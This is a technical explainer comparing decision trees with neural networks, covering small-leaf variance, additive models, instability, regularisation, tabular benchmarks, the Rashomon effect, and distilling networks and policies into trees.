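Better training can improve the tests a tree uses to split its data, but each leaf's output still normally depends only on the training examples that reach that leaf. Each extra split divides those examples into smaller groups.

### Leaves with few examples

Suppose a bank has records of 100,000 borrowers and grows a tree in which every split divides the borrowers evenly. Each leaf estimates a default rate from the m borrowers in it. If the true rate is p, the variance of that estimate is

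p(1 − p)/m.

With n borrowers and L leaves, m is n/L, so the variance grows in proportion to the number of leaves. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the variance) when the true rate is 30%.

| Depth | Leaves | Borrowers per leaf | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3,125 | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 1,024 | 98 | 4.6 points |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3 | 26 points |

Suppose the splits tell us nothing about default, so the true default rate is 30% in every leaf. The best prediction is always "repay", which is wrong for 30% of borrowers. But in a leaf with three borrowers, there is a 21.6% chance that two or three of them defaulted, and the leaf then predicts a default. A tree with leaves of this size misclassifies about 21% of its training examples and about 39% of new borrowers. Greedy induction makes this worse because it picks the splits that happen to produce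 the purest groups in the sample.

In a neural network, every borrower can affect most of the weights, so what the network learns about debt from high-income borrowers also changes its predictions for low-income ones. A tree that tests income at the root splits the two groups and has to learn about debt separately in each branch. Sharing data across the groups helps the network when debt has a similar effect in both, but can make its predictions worse when it doesn't.

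### Why sums are hard for trees

Suppose ten yes-or-no features of a house, such as having a garage, each add $10,000 to a known base price. A weighted sum needs ten weights to describe the price, but a tree needs 1,024 leaves because every feature affects the price, so every path has to test all ten.

Now suppose an estate agent has records of 4,096 sales, four for each combination of features, and that actual prices also vary at random with a standard deviation of $20,000. A shallow tree averages over houses that differ in features it hasn't tested, and each untested feature adds 1/4 to the squared error, with prices in units of $10,000. A deep tree has too few houses in each leaf to average out the random variation, which adds 4 divided by the number of houses in the leaf.

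| Depth | Houses per leaf | Squared error from untested features | Squared error from random variation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 1.50 | 0.02 | $12,300 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.00 | 0.06 | $10,300 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.25 | $8,700 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | $8,700 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | $10,000 |

A weighted sum fitted to the same sales has a typical error of about $1,000, because the fit uses all 4,096 houses to estimate each of the ten weights.

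Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, proved that this weakness also affects numerical features. An additive model is a sum in which each feature contributes through its own curve. Suppose s features matter and their curves are smooth. For axis-aligned trees that predict the average of each leaf, the expected squared error can't fall faster than in proportion to

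n^(−2/(s + 2)),

where n is the number of examples. Methods designed for additive models can reach n^(−2/3) on large datasets, however many features matter. With ten relevant features, halving a tree's error takes about 64 times as much data, compared with 2.8 times for those methods. With twenty relevant features, the tree needs about 2,000 times as much.

The proof covers "honest" trees, which use one sample to choose the tests and another to compute the average in each leaf. In simulations with 50 features, 10 or 20 of them relevant, the error of honest CART trees fell at nearly the predicted rate. Ordinary CART trees had larger errors that fell at a similar rate. The bound holds even for an honest tree with the best possible tests, so Tan and colleagues blamed the averaging within leaves, not the greedy choice of tests.

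Trees are poorly suited to additive data, where each feature's effect doesn't depend on the others, but they can represent interactions between features. If age matters only for heart patients whose blood pressure stayed high, a tree can represent that with two tests, while a plain weighted sum gives age the same effect for everyone. Marton also argues that testing one feature at a time suits tables whose columns measure very different things and makes a tree less likely to fit uninformative features.

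### Small changes in the data

A small change in the training data can produce a very different tree. Quinlan's example for ID3 uses 14 Saturday mornings, including an overcast, hot, humid and calm one labelled suitable. If that morning were labelled unsuitable instead, the four features would lower the entropy by different amounts.

| Feature | Original data | One morning changed |
|---|---|---|
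| Outlook | 0.246 bits | 0.060 bits |
| Humidity | 0.151 bits | 0.258 bits |
| Wind | 0.048 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Temperature | 0.029 bits | 0.128 bits |

ID3 would then put humidity at the root instead of outlook, and all the tests below it would divide different groups of mornings. One wrong record matters much less in a large dataset, but the root can still change if two tests are almost equally good.

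A hospital may retrain its model as it collects more records, and a doctor who has learned to use one tree may then receive another that looks unrelated to it. In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) measured the difference between two such trees by matching the paths of one with the paths of the other and adding up the differences in their thresholds and classes. Under this measure, two trees that test the same conditions in a different order are identical. In six medical applications, choosing trees for stability as well as accuracy made them 38% more stable on average and reduced their predictive power by 4.6%.

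Trees that look different may still predict about equally well. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a guide for physicists, says this is usual when the training sample is large enough, but that performance can vary greatly when the sample is small. With plenty of data, instability therefore matters more to people who want to learn from the tree than to those who only need its predictions.

Searching more widely for a good tree doesn't seem to make it more sensitive to errors in the data than building it greedily. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) tested this on trees that predict the time until an event such as death. When random noise was added to the training features, optimised and greedy trees lost similar amounts of accuracy.

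### Regularising a tree

The simplest ways to regularise a tree are to limit its depth, limit its number of leaves, or require a minimum number of examples in each leaf. All three keep the leaves from becoming too small, but they apply the same limit across the whole tree, even where another split would be useful.

Cost-complexity pruning, the method CART uses, is more selective. It minimises R + α × (number of leaves), the training error plus a penalty for each leaf. To decide what to remove, a program compares each branch with the single leaf that could replace it. If a branch makes R₁ errors with k leaves, and a single leaf would make R₀, the branch is worth keeping as long as α is below

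(R₀ − R₁)/(k − 1).

For example, a branch with five leaves might make 12 errors where a single leaf would make 20. Replacing the branch with that leaf saves four leaves and adds eight errors, so the program removes the branch once the penalty exceeds two errors per leaf. It first removes the branch that adds the fewest errors per leaf saved, then repeats the calculation, which produces a series of smaller and smaller trees. The program then uses cross-validation to choose one of them.

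A fixed penalty per leaf also makes statistical sense. Tan and colleagues showed that the error due to variance grows in proportion to the number of leaves, so a split is worthwhile only if it lowers impurity by more than it raises variance.

However, a smaller tree isn't always better. *Exploring the Decision Forest* describes experiments from 1994 that compared trees of different sizes, all of which classified their training data perfectly. On most of the problems, the smallest trees made more errors on new examples than slightly larger ones. This held even after the researchers removed unrepresentative training samples. Penalizing size is useful because it limits variance, but the shortest explanation of the data is not necessarily the right one.

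Hierarchical shrinkage leaves the tests alone and changes the values in the leaves. Agarwal, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Shrinkage*, start with the average at the root and add the change at each step down the path. They divide each change by

1 + λ/N,

where N is the number of training examples at the node above and λ sets the strength of the shrinkage. A change that rests on few examples therefore counts for less.

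Suppose 200 of a bank's 1,000 borrowers defaulted. The root test sends ten borrowers to the left, four of whom defaulted, and the next test separates those four from the other six. An ordinary tree predicts a 100% chance of default in one leaf and 0% in the other. With λ = 10, the prediction for the first leaf is

20% + (40% − 20%)/(1 + 10/1,000) + (100% − 40%)/(1 + 10/10) ≈ 70%.

For the second leaf it is about 20%. Applicants still follow the same paths, so the tree is just as easy to read.

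Agarwal and colleagues tested shrinkage on 16 datasets. They measured classification by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For trees with 15 leaves, shrinkage raised the AUC by an average of 6.2% for CART and 6.5% for CART with cost-complexity pruning. The gain for pruned trees shows that pruning hadn't removed all the overfitting. Shrinkage never hurt predictions in these tests, and it usually helped more with small datasets and large trees.

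### Regularising a network

Hierarchical shrinkage is closely related to weight decay, a common regulariser for neural networks that adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the loss. A tree's predictions can be written as a weighted sum with one weight for each split, and Agarwal and colleagues proved that hierarchical shrinkage gives exactly the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights.

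Dropout switches off random units at each training step so that no unit can depend too heavily on a few others. Early stopping ends training when the error on a separate validation set stops falling. Early stopping works better for networks than for greedy trees, because a tree that stops at a poor split may miss a good one below it.

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. A flipped or slightly cropped photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the network can learn to ignore such changes. It's much harder to find changes to a loan application that don't affect the correct decision.

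Gradient descent may also regularise a network without an added penalty, an effect known as implicit bias. Suppose a model with weights w₁ and w₂ predicts w₁ + 2w₂ for its only training example, and the right answer is 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this perfectly, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). If both weights start at zero, each step changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁, so training ends at (1, 2), which has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit.

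Mathematicians have proved that this holds for any single weighted sum with more weights than examples, if the weights start at zero and training minimises the squared error. They have also proved that when a weighted sum can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the usual classification loss gradually turns the boundary towards the position with the widest gap on both sides.

For deep networks, the effect is much less certain. They can fit even randomly assigned classes, so their size alone doesn't keep them from overfitting. Many researchers believe that gradient descent leads them towards simple solutions on real data, but the theorems for deep networks cover restricted cases and don't settle what "simple" means. Nobody has shown how much of a practical network's success on new data comes from this implicit bias rather than from its architecture or regularities in the data.

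### Averaging many trees

Averaging the predictions of many trees reduces their variance without making any of them smaller. If each of B trees has variance v, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average is

ρv + (1 − ρ)v/B.

If a single tree's predictions have variance v and the correlation between trees is 0.3, averaging 100 trees removes more than two thirds of the variance, leaving about 0.31v. Adding more trees can't bring it below 0.3v. Random forests lower the correlation by varying the examples and features that their trees use. In the simulations by Tan and colleagues, the error of random forests fell markedly faster than that of single trees, but still more slowly than that of the best methods for additive data.

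Gradient boosting represents sums more directly because it adds the outputs of its trees. In the house-price example, ten trees with one test each can represent the price exactly with 20 leaves in total, while a single tree needs 1,024.

Both kinds of ensemble lose the single path from input to output. A forest of 100 trees of depth ten may apply 1,000 tests to one applicant, and the result depends on the leaves it reaches in all 100 trees. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes that people can rarely read the rules of an ensemble, partly because individual rules in deep ensembles can be too complex. Very small ensembles can be an exception, since ten one-test trees are no harder to read than a list of ten price adjustments. Breiman, who introduced random forests, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an A+ for prediction.

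### Results on tables of data

Most comparisons of trees and networks use tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like the bank's records. In 2022, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux reported that tree ensembles beat deep networks on typical tables. They attributed this to the ensembles' ability to handle uninformative features and irregular boundaries, according to *How Ensemble Learning Balances Accuracy and Overfitting* (2025). Newer models have since closed the gap.

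In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets they had selected by hand from 1,053. When they tuned each type of model and combined its best versions, the strongest neural networks equalled or beat gradient-boosted trees. With tuning alone, CatBoost, a boosted ensemble, came first. Several of the researchers disclosed that they had helped develop models in the comparison.

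TabArena ranks models by Elo ratings, as in chess. A default random forest has a rating of 1,000, and a model with a 400-point lead over another should win on ten datasets for every one it loses. *xRFM* (2025) reproduces some of the ratings from that year.

| Model | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AutoGluon (combines several types of model) | 1,501 |
| TabM (neural network), tuned and combined | 1,416 |
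| XGBoost (boosted trees), tuned and combined | 1,372 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,328 |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,198 |

Tuning and combining raised XGBoost's rating by 174 points, four times the gap between XGBoost and TabM. The uncertainty ranges of TabM and the best version of XGBoost overlap. Erickson and colleagues called the contest between the two families a false dichotomy, because an ensemble of both did better than either.

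Pretrained tabular models have changed the ranking again. Most of them are networks that have already learned from a large number of artificial datasets. They read the labelled rows of a new table and predict the missing labels without changing their weights. They led on small datasets in the 2025 comparison, and by February 2026 *TabICLv2* (2026) described gradient-boosted trees as "dethroned". *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a leaderboard from the end of October 2026 with 99 entries. Its own pretrained model came eleventh with a rating of 1,676, ahead of two other pretrained models, TabPFN-3 (1,626) and TabICLv2 (1,561).

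TabArena splits its rows into training and test sets at random, and predicting those test rows can be easier than predicting for a new hospital or a later year. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes both situations. The three pretrained models it tested did well on datasets of up to 100,000 rows, but boosted trees and conventional networks did better on larger ones and on groups, such as hospitals, that were absent from the training data. Two of the pretrained models didn't run on the largest datasets and were given a random forest's scores there, so the comparison may understate what such models can do. Cheng and colleagues report that newer pretrained models had taken the lead on the benchmark's regression datasets by the end of October.

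None of the 16 models in the original TabArena comparison is a single tree. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, which used the benchmark in May 2026, doesn't list one either. *Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025) includes single trees in its comparison on the 17 TabArena datasets with at most 2,500 examples. These are the average AUCs on the eight datasets with two classes.

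| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Single tree, CART with default settings | 0.660 |
| Single tree, TAO | 0.774 |
| Single tree, tuned CART | 0.778 |
| Single tree, built by a language model | 0.793 |
| XGBoost | 0.839 |
| TabM | 0.843 |
| TabPFNv2 (pretrained) | 0.844 |

Tuning CART, mainly by limiting tree depth and leaf size, raised the average by 0.118. The remaining gap to XGBoost was 0.061, so on these small datasets poor regularisation lowered the average more than using one tree instead of an ensemble did. The measure somewhat exaggerates the effect of poor regularisation, because a fully grown tree gives nearly everyone a risk of 0% or 100% and can't rank people within those two groups.

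The trees in the fourth row draw on outside knowledge. Yakushev and colleagues gave GPT-5 the data, a description of each feature and tools for editing trees, and let it revise each tree for up to 20 rounds. The finished trees make predictions without a language model. They beat tuned CART on 16 of the 17 datasets, although GPT-5 may have seen some of these public datasets during training.

How much accuracy a single tree loses compared with other models varies greatly by dataset. On data about blood donors, TAO's single trees had an AUC of 0.774, higher than any ensemble or network in the comparison. Single trees also had slightly smaller errors than the other models on insurance costs, though the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. But in predicting the noise made by an aircraft wing, tuned CART had an error of 2.99, compared with 1.41 for XGBoost and 1.05 for TabPFNv2. Such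 noise probably varies smoothly with several measurements at once, which a tree can only approximate with many small steps.

### Does readability have to cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that simple models are often accurate enough on structured data. She bases this on the Rashomon effect, Breiman's name for the fact that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, defines the Rashomon set as all models whose training loss is below a chosen limit, usually just above the lowest possible loss.

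*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that a large Rashomon set, the set of models almost as accurate as the best one, is likely to contain a simple model. A large set contains whole neighbourhoods of similar models, and if every complex model has a simple one close to it, each neighbourhood contains at least one simple model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that noise in the data makes the set larger, because models that differ in detail then have nearly the same loss.

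The house-price example shows that noise can make a tree look almost as accurate as a weighted sum. With random variation of $20,000, the best tree misses actual sale prices by about $21,800, and the weighted sum misses by $20,000. If the variation were $100,000, the best tree would have only 16 leaves and would miss by about $100,900, compared with $100,100 for the weighted sum.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin and her colleagues trained a small tree on credit data from the company FICO. It had an accuracy of 72.3% and an AUC of 0.790, about as good as the best neural networks and boosted trees on those data. Repayment depends on many things that a credit file doesn't record, so this is the kind of noisy problem for which the argument leads us to expect a good simple model.

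*Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests a quick check for other datasets. If very different algorithms get similar scores, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model may do as well. The comparison should include simple algorithms, because complex models can score alike even when simple ones do worse. On Yakushev and colleagues' data about contaminated hazelnut spread, XGBoost, TabM and TabPFNv2 had AUCs between 0.975 and 0.988, but the best single tree reached only 0.904. A better small tree might exist, but optimal search usually adds only a point or two of accuracy at a fixed depth.

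The argument's weakest premise is that every complex model has a simple one close to it. Whether that is true depends on what counts as simple. No small tree closely approximates a sum of ten equally important features, but the sum is easy to read. Rudin's claim covers all kinds of readable models, including short rule lists and scoring systems, so poor results from single trees on one dataset don't refute it. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that carefully tuned interpretable models can rival complex ones in some settings.

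A large Rashomon set also makes trees less stable. Bertsimas and Digalakis point out that when many trees are almost equally accurate, a few new records can change which one comes out best. A bank with such data has a good chance of finding an accurate small tree, and can choose one that uses features its staff understand. But other trees with different tests at the root would predict almost as well, so the bank shouldn't conclude that the feature at the root of its tree is the main cause of default.

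## Do neural networks win by what they can represent, or because they are easier to train?

When a neural network predicts better than a decision tree, perhaps no tree of reasonable size could do as well, or perhaps a good tree exists but the usual algorithms don't find it from the available data. The difference matters to anyone who wants a readable model, because better training can help only in the second case.

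In the 2018 paper that introduced VIPER, their method for turning a neural network's policy into a decision tree, Bastani and colleagues wrote that networks do better because they are "better regularized and therefore easier to train", not because they can represent more. They presented this as the key insight of earlier work on copying networks into simpler models, citing a 2014 paper by Ba and Caruana. But that paper compares deep neural networks with shallow ones and doesn't test any decision trees.

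The claim also needs a limit on tree size to be testable. With yes-or-no features, a tree with one leaf for every possible input can compute any rule, so an unlimited tree can represent anything a network can. The practical question is whether a tree small enough to read, or at least to store and train, can match the network.

### The experiment behind the claim

Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, asked why networks with several hidden layers beat networks with only one. They used distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model:

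1. Train a deep network, or an ensemble of them, on labelled examples in the usual way.
2. Run examples through this teacher and record its score for every class. Ignore the original labels.
3. Train a network with one hidden layer to reproduce the scores.

The scores were logits, the numbers that a network computes just before it converts them into probabilities. If a teacher gives three classes logits of 10, 20 and 30, the third class gets a probability above 0.9999. Training a student on the probabilities would give the other two classes almost no weight, but a student trained on the logits also has to learn that the teacher scores the second class above the first.

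In the main test, models had to identify phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, in recorded speech from the TIMIT dataset. The teacher was an ensemble of nine deep networks.

| Model | Trained on | Parameters | Phone error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Three hidden layers | Labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Teacher's scores | 12 million | 21.6% |
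| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | Labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | Teacher's scores | 180 million | 20.0% |
| Teacher ensemble | Labels | 125 million | 18.5% |

When both learned from labels, the smaller shallow network did worse than a deep network of similar size, and making the shallow network 50 times wider didn't help. When the smaller shallow network copied the teacher instead, it did slightly better than that deep network. A shallow network of that size can therefore represent a function as accurate as the deep network's, even though training on the labels didn't find one.

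Shallow networks learned better from another model's scores than from the original labels. Ba and Caruana suggested that this teacher model smooths over mistakes in the labels, and that its scores show which sounds are alike, while a label identifies only one of 183 possible targets. They regarded both effects as forms of regularisation. Shallow networks trained on labels began to overfit before they had learned an accurate function, even with dropout, and training on the teacher's scores prevented this.

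Ba and Caruana drew a more cautious conclusion than the one Bastani and colleagues cited them for. They wrote that the strength of deep networks may come partly from how well they suit current training methods, and that depth may not always be essential. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the shallow student learned from an ensemble and the deep network of the same size didn't. A deep student might have improved too. No shallow student matched the ensemble. Ba and Caruana blamed a lack of unlabelled speech for the teacher to score, but we would also expect this result if the students were too limited in what they could represent.

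Their results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Networks without convolution did poorly at any depth, so Ba and Caruana gave the shallow student one convolutional layer. Such a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can detect a wheel wherever it appears. Distillation lowered the student's error from 21.8% to 14.2%, but a single deep network trained on labels had an error of 12.0%.

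### Shallow students that fell behind

In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to Be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras, Caruana and colleagues (2016) returned to CIFAR-10 with a stronger teacher, an ensemble of 16 networks with an accuracy of 93.8%. They pointed out that the earlier student had about 30 times as many parameters as a deep teacher network, and limited their own students to sizes closer to those of the deep networks. They also used an automatic search to choose each student's training settings, which made careless training a less likely cause of a bad result.

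These are the accuracies of networks with ten million parameters.

| Convolutional layers | Trained on labels | Trained on teacher's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| 4 | 91.75% | 92.6% |

Distillation helped at every depth, and it helped the shallowest network most. But the student with one convolutional layer was still 6.5 points behind the teacher. Tripling its parameters raised its accuracy only to 87.7%, slightly below that of a student with two convolutional layers and one million parameters. No student without convolution got above 74.3%, even with several hidden layers.

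Better training explains at least 2.7 points of the shallow network's original 9.2-point gap. The architecture probably explains much of the rest, since neither a careful search for settings nor extra parameters did much to close it. The contrast with TIMIT makes sense because processing designed by people had already turned the speech data into useful features, while on CIFAR-10 the network had to learn such features from pixels.

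Trees that test one pixel at a time are at a disadvantage because they must learn separately what a wheel looks like in each position.

### Decision trees as students

Frosst and Hinton trained soft trees with oblique splits, first on labels alone and then with the help of neural networks. On MNIST, for example, the second tree was trained on targets that combined the true labels with a network's predictions.

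The share of the gap that distillation recovers is

(distilled tree − tree from labels) / (teacher − tree from labels).

| Dataset | Depth | Tree from labels | Distilled tree | Teacher | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% | 49% |
| Letter (printed capitals) | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% | 17% |

On a third dataset, Connect4, distillation raised a tree's accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%, but Frosst and Hinton didn't give the network's accuracy.

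The MNIST result directly supports the claim about training. A tree of depth eight can reach 96.76% accuracy, so limits on what such trees can represent explain at most about half of the gap. Frosst and Hinton attributed the weaker result from training on labels to overfitting in the lower nodes. They noted that a teacher could also help by labelling new examples if many unlabelled ones were available.

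Later results show that trees can represent solutions that close part of the remaining 83% of the gap on Letter. DTSemNet, a method by Panda and colleagues that encodes an oblique tree as a neural network, reached 89.2% on Letter without a teacher. Its tree had one more level, which doubles the number of leaves, but the eight-point gain over the distilled tree suggests that the training was better too. On Connect4, with the same depth of eight, it reached 82.0%. On MNIST it reached 96.2%, again from labels alone, which is almost as good as the distilled tree.

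These comparisons are rough because the two groups may have prepared the data differently. They still suggest that the 17% mostly reflects how well one method worked in 2017, and that oblique trees of about this size can do considerably better.

### What a failed copy can show

If a small student tree matches the network on new examples, a tree of that size can represent a function that is just as good on that kind of data. Urban and colleagues called such a result an existence proof, and warned that a student might fail simply because nobody had trained it well enough.

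*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of this second possibility. The researchers trained student networks to copy teachers with exactly the same architecture. Capacity couldn't be the problem, because a student with the same weights as its teacher would copy it perfectly. A small student network for handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images once it had enough training examples. A larger one for photographs agreed with its teacher far less often, even after the researchers added artificial images to the training set.

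One reason was that the student didn't match its teacher even on the training examples, so gradient descent had failed to solve the problem it was given. Some students also classified more accurately than their teachers, which was possible only because they had failed to copy them.

*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) found that small students copied their largest teachers worst, and attributes this to a mismatch in capacity. That may be right, since the students were much smaller than those teachers. But Stanton and colleagues found that larger students copied an ensemble hardly any better, so poor copying doesn't by itself show that a student is too small.

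When a very small tree fails to match a neural network, we can test whether the cause is a limit on what the tree can represent. The network can label as many inputs as we like, so data is not scarce, and an optimal solver can search all trees up to depth three or four. Suppose the solver proves that the best tree of depth four disagrees with the network on 10% of a very large sample. This rules out an unlucky sample and a poor search, so the remaining explanation is that no tree of that depth, with those tests, can represent the network's function closely. These solvers can't search larger trees, so the question usually stays open for those trees.

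When distillation produces a better tree, it is also unclear whether poor search or poor regularisation was limiting the original, because distillation may help with both. Bastani and colleagues' phrase combines regularisation with ease of training, but a tree can fail in either respect without the other. In the exclusive-or example with a depth limit of two, CART misclassified two of its eight training examples, although a perfect tree existed. That was a failure of search, which regularisation could not have fixed. A tree that fits every training example but does badly on new ones has overfitted, which is a failure of regularisation.

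### Rules that need an enormous tree

Networks can easily represent some rules that no small tree can, however good the training. Suppose 21 people vote on a proposal and the majority decides. One artificial neuron can compute the result by counting the yes votes and checking whether the total exceeds 10.5. A tree that looks at one vote at a time needs 705,432 leaves to do the same.

With three voters, the tree first checks two votes. If they agree, the result is settled, which gives two leaves, one for yes and one for no. If they disagree, which can happen in two ways, the tree checks the third vote and needs two leaves each time. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 leaves. *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees* (Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu, 2023) also uses the three-vote tree as an illustration.

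With 21 voters, a path can end only when one side has 11 votes. On a path that ends in "yes", the last vote is the eleventh yes. Before it come ten yes votes and some number k of no votes, from 0 to 10, in any order. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, there are C(10 + k, k) such orders. Adding these up for every k gives

C(21, 10) = 352,716

paths that end in "yes", and as many that end in "no". Testing the votes in a different order doesn't help, because all the votes count equally. Every tree that asks no unnecessary questions has exactly this many leaves.

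A tree that is only approximately right can be smaller, but not by as much as one might hope. If all combinations of votes are equally common, these are the best results possible at each depth.

| Depth | Leaves needed | Share of votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 67.1% |
| 11 | 924 | 76.5% |
| 15 | 12,870 | 82.9% |
| 21 | 705,432 | 100% |

No training method can improve on these figures, with or without a teacher. But the result depends on how people vote. If the members belong to two parties and nearly always vote with their party, a tree that tests the votes of two or three members may be right almost every time.

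It also depends on which trees we allow. An oblique split can add up all 21 votes in a single test. An ensemble has no difficulty either, since 21 trees with one test each can simply vote. For forests with fewer trees, Akutsu and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of nodes. For n voters and T trees, this number grows at least in proportion to

(2ⁿ/√n)^(2/(T + 1)).

For a single tree the exponent is 1, so each additional voter nearly doubles the bound. With three trees the exponent falls to 1/2, but the bound still grows exponentially.

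Trees also struggle with problems other than sums. Le and Weber (2026) proved in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* that no tree of polynomial size can tell whether two points in a graph are at most two links apart. This is like asking whether a traveller can fly between two cities with at most one change.

Suppose there are 20 airports where the traveller could change planes, and for each we know whether the first and the second flight exist. There are 2²⁰ timetables with no direct flight and exactly one of the two connecting flights missing at every airport, and the answer for all of them is "no". To answer correctly, the tree must check the missing flight at every airport. Two different timetables have different flights missing, so they can't share a leaf, and the tree needs more than a million leaves. A network needs only one hidden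 unit per airport, to detect whether both flights exist, and one more for the direct flight.

As a remedy, Le and Weber proposed a different student model, a graph neural network that uses a small decision tree as its rule. The network applies the same rule at every point of the graph over several rounds, so the tree stays small because it doesn't have to spell out every round. But their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of points, so their guarantee is practical only for small graphs.

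### When a network has learned a small tree

Suppose instead that a small tree can represent everything the network does. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) asked whether it is then easier to extract the tree from the network than to learn it from the original data.

He defined the task, which he named PAC-distillation, as follows. An algorithm receives a network f, including all its weights, and random inputs from some distribution. It must return a tree g such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

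P(g(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε.

"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the tree must usually come out almost right. In the older theory of PAC-learning, the algorithm sees only examples and their correct outputs. Distillation can't be harder than PAC-learning, because the algorithm can get those outputs by running the network.

Running the network isn't enough to make the problem easy, because finding the smallest tree is still NP-hard. Boix-Adserà therefore also used the network's internal activations, and made an assumption about them called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, for every path that starts at the root of the hidden tree, some weighted sum of the activations equals 1 when an input meets all the conditions on the path and 0 otherwise, and the weights are not too large.

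Take the tree that approves applicants with a steady income or a guarantor. Its paths give four conditions:

- a steady income
- no steady income
- no steady income, but a guarantor
- no steady income and no guarantor

The assumption is that each of these can be read off the network with a suitable weighted sum. The algorithm searches for the tree in two stages. In the first stage, it tries to fit such a sum for every condition on a single feature and discards the conditions with a poor fit. It then extends the remaining conditions by one feature and tests them again, repeating this up to the chosen depth. In the second stage, it uses dynamic programming to assemble the remaining conditions into the tree that agrees with the network most often.

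The search stays manageable because activations of limited size can't represent very many of these conditions at once. For a tree of depth r over d features, the running time is polynomial in d, 2ʳ, the size of the network, and the required accuracy. Learning the tree from random examples probably takes time that grows like d raised to a multiple of r. With 100 features and depth five, 2ʳ is 32, while dʳ is ten billion.

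Boix-Adserà tested the method on random trees with 100 yes-or-no features and depths from two to five. For each depth he generated five trees, trained a network to compute each one from at least 100,000 examples, and tried to recover the tree from the network. At depth five, four of the recovered trees agreed with the originals on essentially all inputs and the fifth on 97%. The algorithm had checked about 540,000 of the 2.5 billion possible conditions. When it kept only the ten best conditions at each stage, the recovered trees agreed with the originals on 69% to 81% of inputs.

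This shows that a network can contain a small tree that an algorithm can extract. It is weak evidence that the network was needed to find the tree, because the experiments include no tree trained directly on the same examples. In tests by van der Linden and colleagues, CART also reached 100% accuracy on data from random trees of depth three, though its trees had a few unnecessary leaves.

The method also needs a network that has already been trained, and the training is the hard part. If an output depends on k of d features, learning it from noisy examples may take on the order of dᵏ steps. Boix-Adserà acknowledged this, describing the approach as learning first and distilling later. The experiments used only networks that had learned artificial trees. A network trained on medical records or photographs may not compute anything close to a small tree, and it may not satisfy the linear assumption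 for the conditions of any small tree.

### Which explanation fits which task

For cart-pole, where a tree with one test is enough, Bastani and colleagues were right. Training was also the obstacle in the exclusive-or example.

On harder control tasks, their claim depends on how large a tree we accept. For half-cheetah, a simulated running task, their distilled tree earned 96% of the network's return but had 9,757 nodes. A tree of that size may be useful for automatic checking. The claim about training won't help a human reader much unless it also holds for a tree small enough to read, and nobody has shown that such a tree could do nearly as well.

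Representation is the main obstacle when many features each contribute a little to the answer and the tree tests them one at a time, as with committee votes and house prices. A teacher can reduce the errors from having too few examples in each leaf, but it can't reduce the number of leaves the function requires. Oblique splits can reduce that number, but they make the tree somewhat harder to read. Photographs are harder still, since the CIFAR-10 results suggest that even neural networks perform poorly on them without a suitable architecture.

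Many tabular datasets fall between these cases. On noisy data such as the FICO credit records, a well-trained small tree is about as accurate as a network, so there is little gap to explain. Where there is a larger gap, a sensible first test is to train the tree on a network's outputs. If that closes the gap, the problem was in the training. If it doesn't, the tree may need more leaves, different features or a better algorithm, and finding out which requires further experiments.

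## How is a neural network's policy turned into a decision tree?

Running the network on new inputs solves the shortage of data near a classifier tree's leaves. Having plenty of examples isn't enough for a policy tree, because its own actions determine which states it will face.

### Trees from classifiers

Trepan, a method from 1996, grows a tree from the root much as CART does, but uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each split. If only 40 training examples reach a node, the program generates the other 960. It draws each feature's value with roughly the frequencies in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path to that node, and uses the network to label each new example. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, also allowed tests such as "at least two of these three conditions hold", which an ordinary tree can express only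 with several splits.

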